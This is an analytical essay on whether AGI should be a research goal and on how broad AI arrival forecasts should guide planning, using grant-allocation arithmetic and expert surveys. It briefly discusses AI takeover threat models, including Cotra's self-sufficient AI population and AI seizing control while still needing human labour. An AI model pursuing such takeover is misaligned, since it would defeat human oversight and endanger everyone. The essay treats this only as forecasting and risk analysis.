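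Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations in their 2025 paper. Researchers should state their goals much more specifically. They should pursue many goals by many methods, for instance by dividing computing power more evenly among them. And they should involve more people in choosing goals, including users, experts from other fields, the workers who label training data and anyone the results will affect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a single goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be for responding to climate change, but think AI researchers should not assume they need one.

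If researchers insist on a single goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already says it wants to benefit all of humanity. They point out that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or students. But somebody must specify which people and which needs before such checks are possible, so their first recommendation is more useful than their proposed goal.

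Some researchers would rather keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that the work by Morris and colleagues eases some of the traps, and that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids them. They would still drop AGI as a goal, and give three reasons. One is that people often like the goal because it unites the field around a single vision, and such unity conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. This does not apply to everyone, because a researcher could aim for a perfect score on Hendrycks's test and still want governments to fund other work. Another reason is that people who pursue AGI often think only about the technology and neglect human needs, so Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would make human benefit the goal instead.

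Their remaining reason, about hype, is more convincing. They think the words "intelligence" and "generality" raise such high expectations that people will keep attaching hopes and fears to AGI however carefully researchers define it. When Fortune paraphrased OpenAI's charter, it changed "most" work to "all" work, which shows how easily a definition can change once other people start using it.

Many researchers may already doubt that AGI should be the main goal. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from people affiliated mainly with academia and 19% from people in corporate research. About 20% of respondents were students, and 53% were in North America. Van der Weij reports in a post on the forum LessWrong that 77% prioritized "designing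 AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing AGI, which 23% preferred.

Respondents chose which topics to answer, so this result may be based on fewer than 475 people. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If only 31% answered the questions on AGI, the result comes from about 147 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which would still leave a large majority. But the sample was not random, and people who chose the topic may have had unusually strong views.

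The two options also overlap, since someone who wants AGI only if its benefits justify its risks could have chosen the first. Van der Weij also reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, so some respondents may have considered pursuing AGI directly to be futile rather than wrong. The poll, which predates Astra, is decent evidence that the researchers who answered had not united behind AGI as a goal, but much weaker evidence that they shared Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' reasons for opposing that goal.

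### Fast learning instead of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also want to replace AGI as the field's goal, but their reasons come from machine learning. Their group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. They argue that people are not general at all. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems good at chess only because other people are worse. He may be the best human player in history, yet he would lose to programs that are not especially hard to write.

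Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They say that a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, since only the first is about people with unlimited resources. Neither is much of an objection to Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask only that a system match the breadth of a well-educated adult.

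Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the term with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has this if it can learn to outdo humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot. They measure it by how quickly the system learns something new. This is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of human performance as the benchmark.

They also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its developers focused on one problem, and training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next digit. If every sequence is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so no method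 can be right more than half the time.

Real problems are not like this, because some patterns are much more common than others. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight for a similar reason. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a system that is good at most of the tasks people care about, although limited computing power might rule one out. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a broad system could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts. This makes their prediction hard to test, because they could describe any successful general system as a collection of specialists.

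They leave open what makes a task useful, but say that economic value or agreement in society might decide it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say researchers should start with that question. A system that learns to trade shares and one that learns to help stroke patients speak again might adapt equally fast, but somebody still has to decide which is worth building.

### Reasons to keep the word

One reply to these critics is that companies will pursue AGI whatever anyone else calls it. Altman and Amodei both find the term vague, but their companies are still trying to build extremely capable general systems. If university researchers gave up the subject, the companies' claims might get less independent scrutiny. However, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to stop treating AGI as their own goal, and researchers can do that while still studying what companies build. Researchers also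 influence which projects get public money, even if they cannot change a company's plans.

A shared word also helps the public discuss what these companies are doing. A voter can ask a candidate for her views on AGI without first reading about benchmarks. This is a good reason to use the word to name a topic, as people use "the economy", but not to use it as a target. The voter and the candidate may still mean different things by it, so at some point one of them has to ask what the other means.

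The strongest reply is that general-purpose systems now exist. The same model might help a hospital summarise records, a school mark essays and a council sort housing applications. A reviewer who examined only one of these uses could miss a fault that affects all three, such as a tendency to misread non-standard English. Gebru and Torres advise against building such systems, but their advice does not cover how to regulate the ones people already use. Regulators need to examine both the shared model and its individual uses, and they can do so without deciding whether the model is AGI.

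### Which traps would remain

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use arguments and examples to support their claim that talk of AGI aggravates the six traps. They do not compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't, so it is unclear how much would improve if people stopped using the term.

The illusion of consensus is the trap that depends most on the word "AGI". If researchers had to write "a system that scores 100% on Hendrycks's test" or "a system that can do any desk job" instead, readers would notice that these are different goals. But the illusion would return if researchers replaced "AGI" with another vague term, such as "superintelligence". Bad science depends only partly on the word. Without it, researchers would find it harder to present any result as a step towards the same grand goal, but they could still call an ability "imagination" or present a lucky result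 as a confirmed prediction.

The other four problems would mostly remain if people stopped saying "AGI". Goldfeder and colleagues drop both the word and the aim of generality, but they must still make a value judgment about which tasks are useful. Companies would still have financial reasons to pursue high benchmark scores. A developer who sells one model for every purpose leaves the same decisions to its users whether or not its advertising mentions AGI. Exclusion would also persist, because a university that cannot afford to train a leading model now would still be unable to afford one.

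## The view that a vague milestone and a broad forecast are enough to plan by

People often plan for events that they cannot define exactly or date. A farmer prepares for winter without fixing the day it begins, and people save for old age without deciding whether it starts at 65 or 75. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, argues that people can prepare for advanced AI in much the same way, without a precise definition of AGI or a confident date for its arrival. He makes this argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026.

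Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal partly because the term hides disagreement. Ord instead uses the term to decide what to do before advanced AI arrives, and he thinks its vagueness does less harm there.

### Hikers in a cloud

Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers looking up from below bring a rope to tie themselves together where they will not be able to see far, and cameras for the view from above the cloud. The haze thickens so gradually that they cannot say when they entered the cloud, and later they cannot say when they left it. But they were inside it at some point and above it afterwards, so they were right to bring both.

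Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, because both names become more ambiguous as people get closer. Someone driving from New York can head west without knowing which towns belong to the region, but two passengers an hour from San Francisco might disagree about whether they have arrived.

Philosophers call a word *vague* if it has borderline cases that no further measurement would settle. The standard example is a heap of sand. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but anyone who keeps applying this rule must eventually call a single grain a heap. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this reasoning, but hardly any conclude that a lorryload of sand is not a heap. Similarly, "AGI" has clear cases even though it has no exact dividing line. A pocket calculator is not AGI, and a system that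 could run every company and laboratory in the world without help would be.

How much the vagueness matters depends on the decision. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI will clearly not exist before 2034 and clearly will by 2037, and a ministry needs four years to train inspectors. If it wants them ready before anyone can reasonably say that AGI has arrived, it should start by 2030, and it can do so without settling which year counts as the arrival. But if the ministry must decide in 2035 whether its rule about AGI covers a particular model, the vagueness is a serious problem.

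Ord's defence is therefore weaker if AI is already near the boundary, and he thinks it may be. He says it is "already getting a bit misty" and mentions Chen and colleagues' argument that current models have general intelligence. He would set the bar higher, but he accepts that this is debatable.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also describes AGI as a cloud, but she concludes that people should stop using the term. She thinks it was helpful while all AI systems were narrow, but stopped being useful as early as 2022. Her reason is that ChatGPT was clearly general in a way earlier systems were not, although it fell short of people in most respects.

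Toner also points out that AI has a jagged profile, so a system might meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. The hikers do not have this problem, because they only have to judge how far they can see. "AGI" is ambiguous between several meanings, which is different from having one vague meaning. If some hikers used "cloud" to mean poor visibility and others used it to mean anywhere above 2,000 metres, they could disagree about whether they were in the cloud even on a clear day. They would need to say which they meant before deciding whether to use the rope.

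### Choosing a milestone for the decision

Ord accepts that AGI is becoming a less useful milestone for planning, and his own forecasts are about transformative AI. He defines this loosely as AI capable enough to cause dramatic changes to civilisation. For example, AI might be able to take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, might have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or might have doubled the speed of technological progress. He chose this point because he thinks most plans should produce their results before it, since any that take longer are likely to be badly disrupted.

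Readers objected that these examples are vague too, and might happen years apart. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He considered one candidate, AI that could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. A forecaster using it would have to work out how hard the last 1% of those jobs are, including any that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. The forecaster would then have to estimate how the date of that milestone relates to the date by which AI has to be safe.

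This is a good reply for someone with a single deadline. But a trade union preparing for mass unemployment and a defence ministry worried about losing control of AI have different deadlines. If AI made half of all workers unemployable ten years before it could take over, a plan that was early enough for the ministry could be far too late for the union.

The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* suggests forecasting a "point of no return", when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. It says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would come after the events people should be paying attention to. It also notes that people might lose the ability to reduce risk gradually rather than all at once, and that forecasting this loss depends on forecasting narrower events.

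In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a more concrete milestone, a *self-sufficient AI population*. It consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power supplies and robots they depend on, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair their own power grid and replace worn-out chips. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and put up new buildings and power stations.

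Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find this forecast crazy. She sees this reaction as an advantage of the milestone, because phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" let people with very different expectations sound as if they agree.

Whether AI reaches this milestone depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do. A system might be able to maintain power stations through robots while people still did the work. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect switching to AI to take a long time, but Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay it within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. She thinks disagreement on this point is a real disagreement about the future, which the milestone helps to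 reveal.

For now, the milestone clearly hasn't been reached, because chip factories and power grids still depend on people. Cotra expects an ambiguous period later, when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. Nobody could test this by removing them all.

Cotra's milestone suits her work on whether AI could take over the world, because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before introducing safeguards, since AI might take control while it still needed people for physical work. The milestone would also be a poor guide for the trade union, because many office workers could lose their jobs long before robots could run a mine.

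### Why the forecast should be broad

Ord thinks most people should have *broad* timelines rather than short or long ones. A broad timeline is a forecast that gives a real chance to a wide range of dates. His first reason is that well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, still disagree after years of argument. To be confident in a narrow range, someone would have to think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly.

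If one expert gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2031 and another gives 10%, someone who trusts them equally should estimate 45%. Averaging their median dates would be a mistake. If the medians are 2029 and 2051, the average is 2040, which may be a year neither expert considers likely.

This argument assumes that the experts are about equally reliable. Finding a serious error in someone's reasoning is a reason to trust their forecast less. But Ord also points out that experts' own forecasts are often broad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of his forecast, runs from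 2027 to after 2050.

Ord breaks Kokotajlo's forecast down by American presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By this forecast, a planner who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038, partly because he expects some of the sources of recent progress to run down. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. He thinks a policymaker who heard such a forecast explained might reply that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. That reply undersells the forecast a little, but he prefers it to "four years", which most people would take to mean between three and five. When the named year passes without incident, they may also stop trusting whoever named it. He worries that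 this will happen in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. *AI 2027* used the year as an illustration, but many news reports presented it as a sharp prediction.

Someone who accepts that forecasts should be broad still has to decide which broad forecast to use. Ord gives about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. These forecasts are for different milestones, so they don't contradict each other. But two people could have equally broad forecasts for the same milestone and still differ this much about the next five years, the period that matters most for many plans.

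### When the date changes the choice

A hypothetical example shows how much precision a planner needs. A foundation can pay for one of three projects. Project A would hire experts to strengthen the safeguards on today's AI models. Project B would set up a university programme that will take years to produce new researchers. Project C would give hospitals reliable backups of their records. The foundation has scored how much good each project would do. It counts transformative AI as "early" if it arrives by the end of 2031.

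| Project | If arrival is early | If arrival is late |
|---|---|---|
| A. Safeguards | 10 | 1 |
| B. University programme | 2 | 8 |
| C. Hospital backups | 6 | 6 |

Let p be the probability of early arrival. A project's expected value is its score in each case multiplied by the probability of that case, added together:

- A: 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p
- B: 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p
- C: 6p + 6(1 − p) = 6

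B is better than C when 8 − 6p is greater than 6, which means p is below 1/3. A is better than C when 1 + 9p is greater than 6, which means p is above 5/9, or about 56%. Between these two points, C is best. A and B are equal at p = 7/15, or about 47%, but each is worth only 5.2 there, compared with 6 for C, so the foundation should choose C.

| Chance of early arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
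| 10% | 1.9 | **7.4** | 6 |
| 30% | 3.7 | **6.2** | 6 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 5.6 | **6** |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.0 | **6** |
| 60% | **6.4** | 4.4 | 6 |
| 90% | **9.1** | 2.6 | 6 |

Precision can change the decision only near a switching point, where the two best projects are worth almost the same. An adviser who says 5% and one who says 30% should both recommend B, even though their figures differ by a factor of six. If they instead say 30% and 36%, one should recommend B and the other C. But if the right figure is 36%, B is worth 5.84, only 0.16 less than C. Choosing B when the right figure is 90% would lose 6.5 points.

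Learning whether AI will arrive early can be worth more than refining the probability. At p = 45%, the foundation should choose C, which is worth 6. If it could find out beforehand whether arrival would be early, it would choose A if so and B otherwise, for an expected value of 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 8 = 8.9. That knowledge would be worth up to 2.9 points. A better forecast that only moved p from 45% to 48% would be worth nothing, because C would still be best.

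The example also shows that a milestone can be vague and still useful, as long as its different readings lead to the same choice. If p ranges from 15% to 25% between stricter and looser readings of "transformative AI", the foundation should choose B on either reading. If p ranges from 25% to 60%, the foundation has to define the term more precisely and ask which event makes the safeguards worth 10. If that event is the arrival of models that can break into hospital computers, the foundation should forecast that, whether or not anyone would call the models transformative.

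To compare the projects by expected value, the foundation has to put all their benefits on one scale. Protecting patients' records this year and reducing a small chance of human extinction are hard to compare, and people who agree about p may score them very differently. Some would also rule out a choice that could leave people with no protection in the worst case, even if its average result were good.

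### Spreading the work

The best project to fund with one grant may be a poor choice for every grant, because most projects have diminishing returns. The tenth safety expert on a team, for example, usually adds less than the first.

Suppose several foundations can make five grants between them and all agree that p is 25%. A first grant is worth 3.25 to project A, 6.5 to B and 6 to C. Each further grant to the same project is worth half as much as the one before. If every foundation chooses B because it looks best, the five grants are worth about 12.6 in total. If two grants go to B, two to C and one to A, the total is 22. Early arrival is unlikely on this forecast, but a first grant to A, which prepares for it, is still worth making.

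Foundations can divide the grants this way only if each knows what the others are doing. Ord makes a similar recommendation in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He thinks governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, though no one person has to prepare for all of them. Someone well placed to help now should do so, but someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up merely because AI might arrive first.

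Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society give it too little weight. He suspects that people already working to make AI go well may be betting too heavily on early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on.

His example of slow work is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have had otherwise. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might come too soon, but many people now tell him it led them to work on those threats. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years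 to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time once they allowed for AI's arrival.

Ord also mentions Giving What We Can, the charity pledge organisation he and the philosopher Will MacAskill started in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members. Such examples show that slow projects can do a great deal of good, but they are all successes. Someone deciding whether to start an organisation should also consider organisations that closed after three years.

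Planning for late arrival also means preparing for a different world. If transformative AI comes in 2035, other companies may be in the lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want. Ord therefore puts less value on plans that rely on today's political leaders or leading companies. He also advises against saying things that, if AI arrived late, would discredit the people who worry about it.

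### Whether most people should still favour early arrival

Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but replied that most people should still focus on AI arriving early. He argues that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival helps less if AI comes soon. He also thinks people can do more good if AI arrives early, partly because fewer others will be working on the problem. In his view, early arrival is also riskier, and it is easier to prepare for a world similar to today's.

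These claims could change the foundation's decision without changing its forecast. Suppose the experts hired for project A would go on to do useful research if AI arrived late, so that A is worth 5 in that case instead of 1. Its expected value is then 5 + 5p, and it is the best choice whenever p is above 3/11, or about 27%. If A is also worth 20 instead of 10 if AI arrives early, it is the best choice whenever p is above 1/7, or about 14%. Ord's one in five chance for the next five years would be enough to favour A. So people who disagree about whether to prioritise work suited to an early arrival may agree about the date and disagree about how much their work would achieve in each case.

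A post in the newsletter Multiplier applies Greenblatt's argument to someone choosing between a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, and starting work immediately in a junior policy job. The post assumes that the degree would make the person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

A simple calculation uses only a median date. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the person can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness are worth the same as seven years without the degree.

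But important decisions about AI will not all come before a single deadline. The post divides the importance of these decisions between periods, using rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed, and adjusts for how much difference one person could make in each period. It counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after the adjustment |
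|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

Before the adjustment, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the adjustment, starting work scores 87 and the degree about 60. The post says the multipliers may be "totally wrong" because they roughly reuse survey answers to a different question. But starting work scores higher even with a much smaller adjustment, since work before 2029 would need to count only 1.2 times as much as work from 2029 to 2036.

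The result is more sensitive to how long the degree's benefits last. If they lasted indefinitely and all work from 2029 on counted equally, work before 2029 would have to count about 2.3 times as much as later work to make starting immediately the better choice. The post doesn't advise everyone against a degree, and its author isn't sure that the AI safety field currently divides its effort badly.

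Other work on this question finds that the answer depends on the goal. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if full automation is two to ten years away. People who can do the work now have the most influence at the early end of that range, while funders have more at the late end because they need time to find good uses for large sums. Efforts to improve a future without a takeover probably achieve most if automation is more than ten years away.

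Part of the reason is that preventing a takeover matters more if the future would otherwise go well. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if full automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. At the upper figure, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as reducing it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case. These estimates depend on contestable judgements, such as how likely a few people are to seize power and how much influence China will have. Forethought calls its note rough and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

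The note partly supports Greenblatt's claim about transfer, since people who do urgent safety research now could move to other problems if AI arrived late. But it says that some work to prepare for a late arrival can't wait. For example, a robust community of AI safety researchers in China would probably take a long time to build, and someone elected to a junior office now might hold a senior one by 2035.

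Work aimed at early arrival can also do harm if arrival is late. One reader argued that companies such as Anthropic use the possibility of early arrival to justify building more capable AI themselves, so that they can make it safe. If so, acting on a short timeline might help bring about early arrival. Another reader thought people preparing for early arrival were putting too much work into making AI systems safe and too little into slowing AI down. He argued that if there isn't time to solve the technical problems, gaining more time is more promising than technical research.

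In the July interview, Ord accepted that work aimed at early arrival has advantages because it is more concrete and fewer people do it. But he rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects with quick results. The chance that AI arrives first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but the project would still be the better choice if it could do ten times as much good as the alternative. He added that people may avoid such projects because they would feel foolish if AI made years of their work pointless, though that regret wouldn't show that starting the project had been a mistake.

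This counters the advice to choose only quick projects, but not Greenblatt's point about transfer. A slow project worth ten times as much as the alternative is easy to recommend, but Ord gives no way to tell how many people have one. Greenblatt's advice was about most people, so Ord and Greenblatt could both be right if such projects are rare.

### When "we don't know" becomes an excuse

Ord's best short answer to when transformative AI will arrive is "we don't know". He warns that governments could misuse this answer. A minister who hears that experts consider both 2028 and 2045 credible might choose 2045 because it requires nothing before the next election. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it may not erupt.

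Another minister might wait until the experts agree, which is sensible when better evidence is on its way and preparation can be quick. But Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI has almost arrived, when only hasty and crude responses will be possible. The foundation would gain none of the 2.9 points from knowing the date if it learned the date too late to start any of the projects.

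In the interview, Ord says the mayor could instead prepare for both an early and a late eruption. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts before they are finished. But it should also start on the earthworks, because if the volcano stays quiet for ten years, a town with only an evacuation plan will have wasted the time it had to protect its houses.

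## How much of the disagreement over dates comes from wording

Ord recommends broad forecasts mainly because well-informed people still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Some of them may disagree less than their dates suggest, because they define advanced AI differently. Someone who expects a system to pass four particular tests in 2030 may agree with someone who expects a system to outdo most professionals at every desk job in 2050.

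One way to measure how much the question affects the dates people forecast is to ask the same forecasters, or similar ones, different questions. The best evidence of this kind comes from surveys that gave different questions to randomly chosen groups of AI researchers.

### Every task or every job

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The results first appeared in January 2024 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found 18,459 working email addresses. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to take part. The survey got 2,778 responses (15%).

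*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some respondents to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others to forecast "full automation of labor", which requires the same for every occupation. It told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

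Each respondent gave three estimates, for example the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and then averaged the curves. The published dates are the years in which the average curve reaches a given probability, not the medians of individual answers.

| Chance of arrival | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
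|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

The respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI, but it should come no later than HLMI. A radiologist's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, writing reports and advising surgeons. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do her whole job. Full automation could even come before HLMI if some tasks belong to no occupation.

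Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differed, but they point out that the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people who expected a war or a ban might have given later dates for full automation.

This assumption probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the HLMI curve rises steadily from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it reaches about 30% in 2037, when the curve for full automation is at 10%. The missing assumption could account for that difference only if respondents thought there was about a two in three chance that some disruption would hold AI back until after 2037.

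Respondents also answered several other questions before the one about full automation. They first said when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and forecast that too. Someone who has just been thinking about child psychotherapists has a hard case in mind, while someone asked about "every task" may picture ordinary tasks and forget the exceptions. If this explains the gap, the later date is more carefully considered, though it could still be wrong.

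Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues mention this as a sign that the survey did not attract mainly enthusiasts. It also suggests that many respondents worked out their forecasts while filling in the form, which would make the wording matter more.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied how people gave their answers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI.

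Among the people who gave years, the forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in about 2040. Among those who gave probabilities, it reached 50% after 34 years, in about 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

A single person could not consistently give both answers, because anyone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 17 years has to think there is at least a 50% chance within 20. But the respondents who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years below 50%, and they had been assigned to that group at random. Many researchers seem not to have a settled timeline that they would give in answer to either question.

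Psychologists call this a *framing effect*, in which people's answers change because of a difference in the question that should not matter. The effect also appeared, in the same direction, in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. They were much lower when the question came with examples of improbable events. Grace and colleagues conclude that where small changes in wording have large effects, even the average answer may be a poor guide to the truth.

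The surveys are more useful for measuring change, because AI Impacts has kept the questions nearly identical from one survey to the next. Researchers expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, whichever way AI Impacts asked them. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

The most recent survey in the series dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the 50% dates had moved to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

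| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but it is still longer than most careers. The forecast date for full automation also moved by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart. A forecast that changes so much so quickly probably reflects a loose impression that full automation is a long way off.

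AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses. It removed those from people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. The respondents answered before the release of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the 2042 date is not evidence of what AI researchers think now.

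### Two tests for general AI

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and are scored on them, has two well-known questions about general AI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests. A user named Anthony (2020) posed the easier one in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the tests for the harder one.

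| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test hard enough to win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Score 90% on questions that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Score highly on a multiple-choice exam covering many fields |
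| Beat about three-quarters of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers | Score 90% on coding problems of the kind used in job interviews |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a large model car from written instructions |

Forecasters have consistently expected the tests in the left column to fall first.

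| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" | "General" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

About 1,800 people have answered the easier question and 1,900 the harder one, according to Metaculus, and many of them probably answered both. The two dates are consistent, unlike those in the AI Impacts surveys, because a forecaster can reasonably expect an AI system to master a school mathematics exam years before it can build a model car. If one journalist reports that Metaculus forecasters expect general AI in 2027 and another reports 2030, both may be describing the same group correctly.

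The names of the questions make such confusion likely. The easier Metaculus question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its text defined "an artificial general intelligence" by the four tests in the left column. An old article that quotes a Metaculus date for AGI may therefore be about a milestone that the site now calls only "weakly general".

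Forecasters do not always read the criteria either. In the forum discussion *Bioweapons are an existential risk*, one person put the chance of AGI by 2028 at perhaps 40%. When another user asked, they said they had not looked at the Metaculus criteria and had been thinking of an AI that could do almost any intellectual task an average person can. For the "weakly general" question, they thought 50% or more was fair. This is only one person, but their view of AI did not change between the two answers.

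Even precise criteria leave room for doubt. In late October 2026, forecasters on the easier question put a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date is possible because the question resolves to the day someone publicly described the winning system, even if the judges decide later that it qualifies. So part of the spread in this forecast comes from doubt about whether an existing system meets the criteria, rather than about future progress.

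The harder question may also fail to measure what people want to know. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, calls the question's definition both too strict and too lax. Slow progress in robotics could keep AI from passing the model car test long after it can do remote office jobs. But a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. An employer who wants to know when AI could replace her accountants would learn little from either date.

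### A date with a condition attached

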